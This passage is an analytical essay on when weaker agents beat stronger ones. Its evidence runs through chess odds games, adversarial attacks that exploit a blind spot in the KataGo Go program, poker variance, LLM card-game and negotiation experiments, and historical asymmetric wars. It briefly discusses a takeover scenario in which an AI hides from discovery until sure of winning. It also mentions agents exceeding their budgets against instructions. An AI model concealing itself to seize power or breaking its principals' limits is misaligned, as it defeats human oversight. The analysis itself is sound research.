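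Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes a larger test on 29 November 2025, in which 19 players at a chess club in Jerusalem played Leela over the internet. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. They earned prize money for wins and draws, and were supervised to prevent cheating. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a single home computer. It gave rook odds in 31 of the 38 games, against players rated from 1900 to 2463.

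Leela won 18 of the 31, drew 8 and lost 5. We can turn this into a rating as follows:

1. A draw counts as half a point, so Leela scored 18 + 4 = 22 points and its opponents scored 9.
2. The ratio of the scores is 22/9, or about 2.44.
3. The Elo formula converts this ratio into a rating difference of 400 × log₁₀(2.44), or about 155 points.
4. The opponents' average rating was 2166, so Leela performed at 2166 + 155 = 2321.

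Leela's rating when it plays with all its pieces is above 3600, according to VnExpress. At that rating, opponents averaging 2166 would be expected to score about one point in 3,800 games, though the rating formula is crude for gaps this large. With an extra rook, they scored nine points in 31 games. They still lost the match, which most chess players a few years earlier would have thought impossible for masters with an extra rook and plenty of time.

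With only 31 games, the 95 per cent range for Leela's performance rating is wide, from roughly 2220 to 2460 if we treat the games as independent. The field may also have been stronger than its ratings, because 12 of the 17 players who received a rook were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings. In the 17 games against opponents rated 2150 or more, Leela's performance rating was 2417. The developers explain that Leela accepts early draws by repetition when its position is bad. Weaker players take those draws, but stronger ones play on and sometimes lose.

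All five people who beat Leela simplified into endgames they could win, as titotal had done. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97 per cent, measured by comparing each move with Stockfish's choices, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. Leela kept the positions complicated until its opponent overlooked a deep tactic. A single serious mistake usually made the game close, and smaller mistakes then decided it.

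The same project collected blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, played since February 2025. Most gave each side three minutes plus two seconds a move. Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 against opponents with an average rating of 2714, for a performance rating of 2909. The developers put the break-even points, the ratings at which a person would score half, roughly as follows, with Leela's measured performance as the figure for rook odds in blitz.

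| Handicap | Time limit | Break-even rating |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | Classical | 2600 |
| Rook | Classical | 2400 |
| Two knights | Classical | 2000 |
| Rook | Blitz | 2900 |
| Queen | Blitz | Near International Master level |

Leela also moved at blitz speed in Jerusalem, so the gap of nearly 600 points between its two rook-odds performances comes mainly from how much time its human opponents had to think. A gap that large multiplies the ratio of expected scores by about 30. The usual estimate is that blitz play is about 500 points weaker than classical play, and the developers suggest that the difference is larger in odds games. They estimate that just halving the base time from 90 minutes to 45 raises the rating a person needs by about 100 points.

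A point of material does not offset a fixed number of rating points. The developers once estimated that it offset about 70. After Jerusalem, they valued a rook at only about one point of material more than a knight at the start of a game, but their break-even ratings for the two handicaps differ by 200 rating points.

### A prize for beating Leela, and who keeps playing

In March 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could win more games than he lost against its engine, Leela, over 30 consecutive blitz games within 16 hours. Leela started each game without its queen, and its opponent started without only a knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 per cent in roughly the first 300 games against International Masters and a grandmaster, played at three minutes a game with no added time. The organisers then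 allowed an extra second per move.

Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, won the prize after several more days with a total of 20–14. The runner-up, International Master Felix Xie, scored 25–32. Two others scored about 30 per cent, and nobody else came close to that. Leela performed at about 2580 on the international federation's blitz scale at the slower time limit, and more than 100 points higher in the faster games.

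Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second mattered. Players often failed to win endgames in which they were still a whole piece ahead. For the next challenge, the organisers removed both of Leela's knights, which they considered a slightly larger handicap. Kacper Drozdowski, one of the two players who had scored about 30 per cent, convincingly beat Leela without its knights in test games with the extra second.

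Xiong lost on his first day and said that earlier practice against the queen-odds bot had helped him. Another strong player, commenting on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, lost his first few games at queen odds but had a winning record after about 70. Their opponent did not adapt to them as they practised, and the only consequence of a defeat was lost time.

Most of the bots' million or more games were casual ones on the chess site Lichess, where people choose their own handicap and decide when to stop. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* gives reasons to think these games overstate Leela's strength. People who start winning regularly tend to quit or move to a harder setting, while those who keep losing stay interested and play on. Leela moves fast, and people who match its pace play worse than usual. A commenter added that people may resign early because the games don't affect their ratings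 and Leela always accepts a rematch. A single user with over a thousand games produced a spike in one graph. The analyst guessed that these effects inflated Leela's estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points. The Jerusalem match avoided most of these effects.

A commenter in the same discussion, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in his life, beat Leela when it played without both bishops and both knights. It took him about ten attempts. He thought that superhuman search helps much more when there are many moves to search. Once Leela was down to a king and rook, it had so few moves that he could check his safety against each one. This is a second reason for the weaker player to trade pieces, since the stronger player's skill at finding good moves matters less when few are available.

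### How a weak Go program beat a superhuman one

In the chess matches, the weaker side had more material to make up for its lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that a much weaker player can also win without such help. They trained an opponent, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could test how that copy would respond to any position, but it could not read the copy's internal settings.

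The researchers' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing its turn too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It was trained with about 0.1 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

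So they trained another adversary with about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then captures it. KataGo's network misjudges such rings. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

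This adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without look-ahead. It won 97 per cent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which already makes KataGo much stronger than any human. Examining more positions helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82 per cent of 50 games at a million positions per move and 72 per cent at ten million, which takes over an hour a move on high-end home equipment.

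Human amateurs beat the adversary at ordinary Go, professionals beat those amateurs, KataGo beats the professionals, and the adversary beats KataGo. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle because they give each player a single number. Any claim that ranks agents simply as more or less capable has the same limitation.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones, an advantage with which a human professional would beat virtually any opponent every time. Pelrine therefore won with fewer resources as well as less general skill than the bot.

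KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and a copy with the same blind spot never punishes it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, consider this a likely cause. They tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each:

- KataGo's developers had added hand-made examples of the trap to its training. A new version of the ring attack still won 56 per cent of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
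- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The last attacker won 42 per cent at the same search level. A fresh one, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, won 81 per cent when the defender examined 512 positions per move but only 4 per cent at 4,096.
- They built a strong Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer. It lost 78 per cent of its games to a ring attack, again at 65,536 positions per move.

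Another adversary found an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason. This adversary won 91 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

Defending against any one known attack took little computing power. The versions of KataGo trained to do so beat the old adversaries nearly every time, but failed against variations that a person would hardly notice. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a program fully safe, but in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

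The attackers had advantages that a weaker agent can't count on. Their target never changed while they studied it, and they could practise against it in private without limit. A program that learned from its first defeat, or whose owners kept others from testing copies, would be harder to beat. But keeping copies private may not be enough on its own. The adversary trained on KataGo won 6 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never played. People later used the same strategy against several more, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

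### How poker hides a large advantage in skill

Luck plays little part in the result of a chess or Go game, but in poker the better player often loses a hand because of the cards. Pluribus, a program from 2019, plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which each player has two private cards, shares five others and may bet everything at any time. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, tested it over 10,000 hands against 13 professionals, five at a time, who had each won more than a million dollars at poker.

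Pluribus won about $4.80 a hand in a game where the larger of the two compulsory opening bets is $100. In Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*, Brown says elite professionals hope to beat weaker players by roughly this much. Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6 player poker* reports that professionals consider the margin decisive.

Yet the result is only moderately certain. Brown and Sandholm used a statistical technique to remove much of the luck and still had a standard error of about $2.50 a hand. Since that is the error in an average over 10,000 hands, the result of a single hand typically varied by about 100 times as much, or $250. The advantage in skill was about a fiftieth of that variation. If we take the measured advantage as exact and the hands as independent, Pluribus would be ahead about 58 per cent of the time after 100 hands,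 73 per cent after 1,000 and 97 per cent after 10,000. Without the adjustment for luck, it would need even more hands to be ahead as reliably.

In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Chris Ferguson lost about $2.50 a hand, but even 5,000 hands were too few to rule out bad luck.

The exponent in the contest success function is close to zero for one hand of poker and high for a contest of many thousands of hands. A stronger player should therefore split a conflict into many small bets, and a weaker one should stake everything on a few large ones. A weaker side's victory in a single war is comparable to a result somewhere between one hand and a long session, depending on how many separate decisions and accidents contributed to it.

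Pluribus follows a fixed strategy and, unlike the odds versions of Leela, doesn't look for its opponents' weaknesses. It works out how it would bet with every hand it might hold, so that its bets reveal little about its cards. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a perfect strategy cannot lose on average from an even start, whatever the opponent does. Brown and Sandholm had no such guarantee with six players, but Pluribus still won. The same approach would not be enough for a chess player who starts a queen down, because a strategy that is safe against perfect play only guarantees that the player loses by no more than necessary. To win, that player has to rely on the opponent's mistakes and accept that a better opponent could exploit the attempt.

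### When the rules are not fixed

A chess program that starts without a rook can never build another one. Outside a game, an agent that starts at a disadvantage can earn money and recruit allies, and a clever enough one may invent a weapon that nobody has planned for, so the initial handicap matters less the longer the conflict goes on. titotal accepts that secrets, inventions and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side.

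The weaker side can recruit and invent too, and it may begin with a far greater advantage than an extra queen. titotal's example is an AI that people discover early, while it still depends on them for electricity and computers and faces all the world's armed forces. A reader objected that such an AI would avoid discovery until it was sure of winning. Chess games can't settle this objection, because both players see the whole board. Poker is closer because some cards are hidden, but the players still know which cards are in the deck.

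Trading down is also less attractive in war than in chess, because a government that exchanges armies one for one loses people, while a chess player who exchanges knights loses nothing he cares about. Chess players have no reason to seek a settlement, unlike the two states in Fearon's model, because one player's gain is always the other's loss.

The effect of thinking time is more likely to carry over. Strong players with an extra rook could hold their own at ratings about 600 points lower when they had hours instead of minutes to think. People facing an opponent that acts much faster than they can reply would lose that benefit unless they had prepared their responses in advance or could slow the conflict down. They could also cut the opponent's communications or supplies, for instance, to leave it with less to work with, as titotal did by exchanging pieces. But unlike a chess player, who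 can count the pieces, people in an open conflict may not know whether they are still ahead.

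## AI systems against weaker AI systems and against people

Leela and KataGo each play only one game, so their results don't show whether a more generally capable agent also wins contests it was never trained for. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, allow a more direct test because they differ widely in ability and any of them can read the rules of an unfamiliar game and start playing.

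### Fifty newly invented card games

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that invents two-player card games. The players hold hidden cards and bet against each other, and whatever one wins the other loses. The researchers chose 50 varied games from 2,000 the program had produced, and had twelve models play more than 40,000 matches. Nine models played in April and May 2026, and three newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, joined in September. Because the games were new, no model could have memorised how to play them.

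One game uses eight cards: the ten, jack, queen and king of two suits. Each player gets three cards and ten chips, and puts three chips into the pot. The players bet, sometimes peek at one of their opponent's cards, and in some deals can swap a card. The higher total wins, after adding three points for a pair of jacks and subtracting three for each king.

Each model has a rating in chips, and the difference between two ratings predicts the average margin per game, which is the winner's gain plus the loser's loss. GPT-6 Astra came first with +0.72, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came last with −2.56. The predicted margin between them is 3.28, and the actual margin was 3.20. But the four best models were within 0.1 of one another, and GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.4, an earlier model from the same company, by only 0.02 chips a game. Of the 47 pairs of models that played each other, the higher-rated model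 came out ahead in 41, and chance could explain the other six.

The ratings spread out as the games get harder:

| Model | Easiest third | Middle third | Hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.32 | −2.53 | −3.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.08 | −0.43 | −0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.21 | +0.14 | +0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.21 | +0.63 | +1.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.03 | +0.77 | +1.29 |

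In the easiest third of the games, all the models except Llama are within half a chip of one another, and the overall winner is slightly below average. The hardness score is based partly on the models' results, which could exaggerate the pattern, but the researchers found nearly the same spread when they sorted the games by a measure that uses no results. Larger payoffs explain part of the pattern. On the eight hardest games, the gap between the best and worst model was 1.7 times the gap across all 50, or 1.35 times after adjusting for payoff size.

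Two features of a game widened the gap between strong and weak models most. One is the number of different situations a player can face. The other, called temporal contingency, is how much the best choice now depends on cards the player hasn't seen and on what both players do later. This second measure reflects luck as well as planning. A single bet on a fair coin would get the highest possible score, although skill can't help because the player can do nothing to predict or change the result.

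The weak models lost mostly through simple errors. More than half of their deficit against the top six came from deals in which they held weak hands, and the mistake that lost them the most was calling a bet with such a hand.

### How close the best models are to perfect play

A computer can work out perfect play for 27 of the 50 games. As in two-player poker, perfect play cannot lose on average from an even start. Shadarevian and colleagues tested models against it. The five strongest broke even, and the three weakest lost about 0.9 chips a deal. GPT-6 Astra chose a move that lost it nothing 99 per cent of the time.

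A model far more capable than GPT-6 Astra would therefore gain almost nothing against it in these 27 games. The same is true of noughts and crosses, which two competent adults always draw. The hardest games are too large to solve, so nobody knows how much better than the best models a player could be at them.

The gap between strong and weak models narrowed in games where the best choice depends heavily on the opponent. Each match was a single deal and the models remembered nothing from earlier ones, so they could not study an opponent as KataGo's adversary did. In a separate test, models played against fixed programs and were sometimes told the program's strategy. Knowing it gained them about 0.7 chips a game. In five games where the researchers could calculate the best possible reply, GPT-5.4 achieved essentially all of the possible gain when told the strategy and 81 per cent when not.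 Llama achieved 53 per cent either way. That suggests an agent needs some skill to benefit from knowing its opponent's strategy, but across all 20 games in the test there was no clear evidence that strong models benefited more than weak ones.

The researchers also built six other games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation, and the models ranked in nearly the same order across them as in the card games (a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 means the same order). A well-known ranking of chatbots, based on which answers people prefer, predicted the results less well (0.72), so being a better chatbot is only a rough guide to winning. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, likewise found that skill at a particular contest rises with general skill only over a limited range.

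### Whether a lead in computing power keeps paying

Developers make models more capable largely by training them with more computing power. If each further increase helps less, a developer with little money might eventually catch up with the richest ones, and large gaps in capability would be temporary.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this will happen. They measure a model by its *loss*, which is how badly it predicts text. Loss falls as computing power C rises, roughly according to

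loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of computing power removes the 1.7. The rest shrinks, but more and more slowly.

Suppose two developers each start by spending $1,000 on training. Better chips and methods make each dollar go about 3.9 times as far every year for both. One keeps spending $1,000 on each new model, while the other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year.

1. At the start, both models have a removable loss of about 0.85.
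2. The gap between them is widest after a little over three years, at about 0.20. The richer developer is then spending about 70 times as much as the poorer one.
3. After ten years, the richer developer is spending over 300,000 times as much, but the gap has fallen to about 0.09.

Gundlach and colleagues had limited data for checking this prediction. Cheap models had been catching up with the best ones on a test of exam-style questions, but when they compared models by size instead, the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

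They also acknowledge that the argument may fail in conflicts. Predicting human text is a fixed task, and two models that do it well will perform similarly. An opponent, however, can look for situations that the other side handles badly, and a small difference in performance can decide who wins, as in a running race.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) takes up this problem. All three researchers who wrote the earlier paper also worked on this one, so it is largely a correction of their own work. It shows that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows extraordinarily slowly with computing power.

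Playing strength in games has no such limit, or at least none nearby. Fogelson and colleagues measure it using the contest success function with m = 1, where a player's chance of winning is its share of the combined strength. In several board games, strength has followed a power law in training compute, so a developer whose compute grows faster also gains strength faster.

Suppose a small model, a large model and a person all start with a strength of 1. The small model doubles its strength every year, the large one quadruples it, and the person's strength stays the same.

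| Years | Small model beats the person | Large model beats the person | Large model beats the small one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 80% | 67% |
| 5 | 97% | 99.9% | 97% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

Both papers can be right, because the two models become almost equally good at beating the person while the small one becomes steadily worse at beating the large one. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a cheap smartphone can now defeat a world chess champion, so it hardly matters to a person whether the opponent runs on a phone or a supercomputer. The phone would still lose to the supercomputer unless both played well enough to draw.

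The example is discouraging for people because the small model's progress does not help them. If the model worked for them, its progress would help only against other small models. To protect people from a stronger AI system, weaker ones have to be able to compete with it, and how well they score on tests with a maximum mark matters little.

Small differences in reliability also grow over long tasks. Suppose two agents score 99 and 99.9 per cent on a test of single steps, and a plan works only if every step succeeds. The first agent has an even chance of completing a plan of 69 steps. The second has an even chance at 693 steps, where the first would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. This calculation assumes that agents can't recover from mistakes, and the gap would be smaller if they could notice and repair them.

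Fogelson and colleagues say their framework does not cover contests in which only rank matters. If a government gives contracts to whichever developer has the best model, the leading developer may win every one with only a tiny advantage. But chance helps the runner-up in such contests, as it does in poker.

The forecasts in both papers depend on how much developers spend and whether they share their methods. Developers can keep multiplying their spending only while revenue grows fast enough to pay for it, and if they stop, the gap in computing power may shrink. If the leaders keep their best methods secret, the others will catch up more slowly.

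### Stronger and weaker models haggling over a price

Unlike the card games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, bargaining can leave both sides better off. The bargaining model predicts that a settlement will fall between the worst terms each side would accept. Several experiments have tested whether a more capable agent gets a larger share of the gain from agreeing.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate simulated sales of real products, from electronics to houses. The seller knew the wholesale cost, the buyer had a budget, and both knew the retail price. The researchers first used DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators they tested, on both sides as a baseline, then replaced one side with a weaker model.

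- With a weaker seller, the buyer paid 7 to 14 per cent less than in the baseline.
- With a weaker buyer, the buyer paid 1 to 2 per cent more.

These percentages come from average payments of over a million dollars, so the houses affect them far more than the electronics do. All the models are now old, and the figures cover only 39 negotiations that every pairing completed.

The seller's skill mattered more than the buyer's in other pairings too. The best and worst buyers facing the same weak seller obtained discounts that differed by 2.6 percentage points, while discounts for the same weak buyer differed by 14.9 points depending on the seller. This may be partly because only the seller knew the price below which the sale would make a loss.

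Buyers with less money obtained larger discounts, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the lowest and highest budgets. This was partly because many buyers stopped haggling once the price was within their budget, although their instructions were to get the lowest price possible. Some told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the retail price. The result is therefore not simply an example of Schelling's point that weakness can be an advantage in bargaining.

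A limit also helps an agent only if the agent keeps to it. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smallest models, went over its budget in about 12 per cent of cases, compared with under 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. A seller who knows that a weak model may exceed its limit has a reason to keep pressing for a higher price.

### A market with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) came closer to ordinary trade. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a $100 budget. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then advertised the items, haggled and made deals without consulting the people they represented.

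The company ran the market four times with the same employees and possessions. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees exchanged goods based on only one run, an all-Opus run in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The deals in the mixed runs, which were used to compare the models, involved real possessions but were not carried out.

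People represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial, since half of all items sold for $12 or less. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65.

The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Haiku at 4.06 and deals made by Opus at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher, a split that could easily be due to chance.

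Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to how many items it sold or at what price, once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set. So a person with the weaker model could not make up for the disadvantage by telling the model to bargain harder. But this was a friendly market among volunteers who all worked for the company whose models they were testing.

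### Claiming more and creating more

A stronger negotiator can earn more by taking a larger share or by finding a deal that is worth more to both sides. Shadarevian and colleagues built a negotiation that allows for both. The players had to settle four issues, and each had private reasons for caring about some more than others. Models that ranked higher in the card games tended to earn more for themselves, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The correlation between rank and the total value of their deals was weaker, at 0.54. The weaker half of the models made all but one of the deals in which a player accepted less than it would have had by walking away.

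*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which studies bargaining between firms in a supply chain, puts more weight on the gains from skill and calls capability "the value-creation lever". It also describes how a firm can gain an advantage by appointing an agent that behaves more patiently than the firm would, even though delay costs the firm the same whoever negotiates. In the experiments, each side knew how patient the other was, so the results don't show whether this works when patience is private.

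Bargaining power helps an agent only if the agent uses it. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied how good each side's alternatives were and how urgently it needed a deal. Most of the models ignored these differences. Sellers in a weak position still opened with very high prices, and the models tended to concede *more* when they were in the stronger position. As a buyer, OpenAI's o4-mini made its largest concessions when it had the advantage. For these models, a bargainer's resources and position would have poorly predicted the price.

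The bargaining experiments are weaker evidence that the stronger agent gets its way than the ranking of winners suggests. Opus gained a few dollars per item, but a Haiku agent could always decline and deal with someone else, which limited how much Opus could take. Zhu and colleagues also fixed the buyer and seller roles in their simulations and capped each negotiation at 30 rounds. That left no time for the stronger agent to build a reputation, gather allies or cut off the other side's alternatives, or for the weaker agent to learn from a bad deal.

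### Changing what the other side wants

Bargaining means finding terms the other side will accept given its goals, while persuasion can change those goals and so remove the conflict. Suppose one neighbour wants to cut down a shared tree and the other wants to keep it. The first could pay for permission. If he instead persuades the second to want a sunny garden more than the tree, he gets everything he wanted without paying.

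Persuasion can therefore get an agent more than the bargaining range allows, because someone who no longer wants the disputed thing will give it up even if he could easily have defended it. It also makes the result harder to judge. The second neighbour now has the garden he wants, so by that standard he has lost nothing. Whether he has been wronged depends on how his mind was changed. He may have been helped if his neighbour truthfully told him the tree was diseased, but he was tricked if the neighbour invented the disease.

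People who care about something the way Luther cared about his writings will be hard to persuade, however capable the persuader, though a persuader may still be able to trick them.

People who don't know they are in a conflict cannot use most of the defences that help a weaker side, such as committing in advance, taking more time to think or looking for a better offer. The employees represented by Haiku could have asked for a different agent or compared its deals with past prices for similar items, but they had no reason to because the prices looked fair to them.

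## The record of unequal wars, conquests and contacts between species

The weaker agents in Anthropic's market could refuse a bad offer and deal with someone else, which a country facing an invasion usually can't do. The fighting may also last for years, which gives each side time to find allies, change its methods or wear the other down. Wars include much of what the bargaining experiments left out, but nobody assigns strength at random in a war, so it is harder to tell why the winner won.

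### How often the weaker side wins

The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft compared unequal wars from 1800 to 1998 in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001). He measured each side's strength as its population multiplied by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's figure because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere. He included a war if the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's, which means the stronger side had at least a tenfold advantage before halving.

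This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because the measure multiplies population by number of soldiers, and the two tend to rise together. A state with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent qualifies. In 1965 the United States had about ten times North Vietnam's population and ten times its soldiers, which gives a ratio of 49 to one even after the product is halved.

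The weaker side won nearly 30 per cent of the wars. Arreguín-Toft's book *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005) shows that the weaker side's share of victories grew over time. The French Ministry of Defence's summary of the book, *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »* (2013), includes the number of wars behind each percentage.

| Period | Wars | Stronger side won | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|---|
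| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 51.2% |

The stronger side won 71 per cent of these unequal wars over the whole period, but only about half of those fought after 1950.

Arreguín-Toft's 2001 paper exaggerates the trend by counting stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side. Unfinished wars can only fall in the most recent period, so this rule inflates the weaker side's share of wins in that period. If, say, five of the weaker side's 22 wins after 1950 were really draws or unfinished wars, it would have won 40 per cent outright instead of 51.

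Whether a stalemate is a defeat depends on what each side wanted. A strong state that invades to install a friendly government and fails has not prevailed. The weaker side may not have prevailed either if half its country is still occupied. But Henry Kissinger wrote in 1969 that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose", and insurgents who only want the foreigners to leave may be content to keep a stalemate going until that happens.

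### Fighting for survival and fighting for less

*Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) explains powerful countries' defeats by weaker opponents in terms of what each side has at stake. The insurgents in Algeria and Vietnam could not invade France or the United States. The war was "total" for the insurgents, because a foreign army occupied their country, but "limited" for the foreign power, whose survival was never in question.

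A government fighting a limited war has to justify the people and money it commits against everything else its citizens want. At the height of the ground war in 1968, about 0.25 per cent of Americans were serving in Vietnam. The United States had the people and money to send many more, but its voters would not have accepted that. Mack describes the war as having two fronts, a bloody and indecisive one in Indochina and a mostly nonviolent one in American politics, where the outcome was decided.

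A stronger side's military success could even lead to its political defeat. French troops destroyed the insurgents' network in the city of Algiers in 1957, partly by torturing prisoners. The insurgents never regained the military initiative, but news of the torture strengthened opposition to the war in France, and within about four years the French had given up Algeria.

Mack's argument that the weaker side benefits from having more at stake does not easily explain the nineteenth century. European powers had little at stake in most of their colonial wars then too, and they won nearly all of them. France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000, then failed to hold it after 1946 with nearly 200,000. Mack explains that the earlier resisters usually met European armies in open battle and lost before anyone in Europe could tire of the war, so a greater stake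 helps the weaker side only if it can avoid a quick defeat.

Arreguín-Toft also objects that strong states often care a great deal about distant wars. Britain fought two small Boer republics in southern Africa from 1899 to 1902 because its leaders thought the sea route to India, and so the empire, depended on the region. American leaders came to believe that their country's credibility depended on South Vietnam. We therefore can't infer much about a state's determination from its strength.

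### Same and opposite approaches

Arreguín-Toft's own explanation is based on how the two sides fight. A *direct* approach targets the opponent's armed forces to destroy its capacity to fight, while an *indirect* approach targets its will to fight. The weaker side takes the indirect approach through guerrilla warfare, and the stronger side through what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, chiefly by attacking civilians.

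If both sides use the same approach, nothing offsets the stronger side's advantage, so it should win quickly. If they use opposite approaches, the war should drag on until the stronger side's public or leaders lose patience. The results fit this pattern. The stronger side won 76 per cent of the wars in which both used the same approach, and these wars lasted 2.7 years on average. When the two sides used opposite approaches, wars lasted an average of 4.9 years and the weaker side won 63 per cent of them.

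In Vietnam, American units nearly always beat North Vietnamese regulars in pitched battles, so the North put more of its effort into guerrilla warfare. Large American sweeps against the guerrillas killed many civilians and turned potential allies into enemies. The North had separate forces trained for open battle and guerrilla war, while the American army had trained mostly for a land war in Europe.

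However, the theory leaves most of the weaker side's victories unexplained. We can work this out from Arreguín-Toft's percentages:

1. Only about 22 of the 170 wars he divides by period involved opposite approaches. The weaker side won about 14 of them.
2. It also won 24 per cent of the other 148, or about 36.
3. So roughly seven in ten of its victories came in wars in which the theory predicts its defeat.

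The theory also explains little of the trend. Wars in which the two sides took opposite approaches rose from 6 per cent of the total in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22 per cent after 1950. At the average rates of victory, this would have raised the weaker side's share of wins by about six percentage points, but the share rose by 39.

Classifying the approaches also takes judgement. A bombing campaign that accepts civilian deaths counts as barbarism if it continues after damage reports have cast serious doubt on its effectiveness. Barbarism is an indirect attack, which the theory expects to fail against a direct defence, so the classification partly depends on whether the bombing was already failing. Arreguín-Toft also had to assign each side a single approach in 39 wars that had several phases or fronts. He argues that this makes the test harder for his theory, and the pattern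 is stronger when he counts each phase separately, with the weaker side winning 78 per cent of the phases in which the two sides used opposite approaches. He acknowledges that many records of colonial and civil wars lack figures for the forces involved or a description of how they fought.

### When victory requires the loser to cooperate

In *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007), the political scientist Patricia Sullivan argues that military strength matters more for some war aims and resolve matters more for others. An army can seize an island or drive another army out of a province whatever the people there think. But it needs their compliance to establish a new government or end their support for rebels, and they may endure a great deal of suffering before they comply. The strong state can count its opponent's tanks in advance but can't measure how much the opponent will endure, so it is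 more likely to underestimate what it will take to win this second kind of war.

Patricia L. Sullivan's 2008 study of interventions by major powers found that 75 per cent succeeded when force alone could achieve the aim, but fewer than half did when the aim depended on the target's compliance. The first kind lasted 15 months on average and the second lasted 36 (Scholars Strategy Network, *Patricia L. Sullivan*).

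Sullivan also built a model to predict who would win, using the type of aim, the type of opponent and whether each side had an ally. According to the University of Georgia's *Power play*, it correctly predicted the outcome of 80 per cent of the 122 wars and interventions since 1945 in which a major power fought a weaker opponent. It gave the Soviet Union a 7 per cent chance of success in Afghanistan, where it wanted to keep a friendly government in place. It gave the United States a 93 per cent chance in the Gulf War of 1991, where the aim was to drive Iraq's army out of Kuwait.

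The Women Also Know Stuff page *Patricia Sullivan* describes her later dataset, which covers all military interventions by the United States, Britain, China, France and Russia between 1946 and 2003. The dataset records how well force worked as an instrument of policy, which is a closer measure of whether the strong state prevailed than who won the battles.

Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson's *Rage Against the Machines* (2009) examines 286 insurgencies since 1800. It also finds that governments and occupying powers won less often in the twentieth century, and attributes this to mechanisation. Soldiers who live on bases and travel in armoured vehicles learn less from local people than soldiers who go on foot and buy food in the villages, so they are worse at telling insurgents from everyone else. On this account, an army with more machinery can be less able to achieve its government's aims.

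### What these wars say about capability

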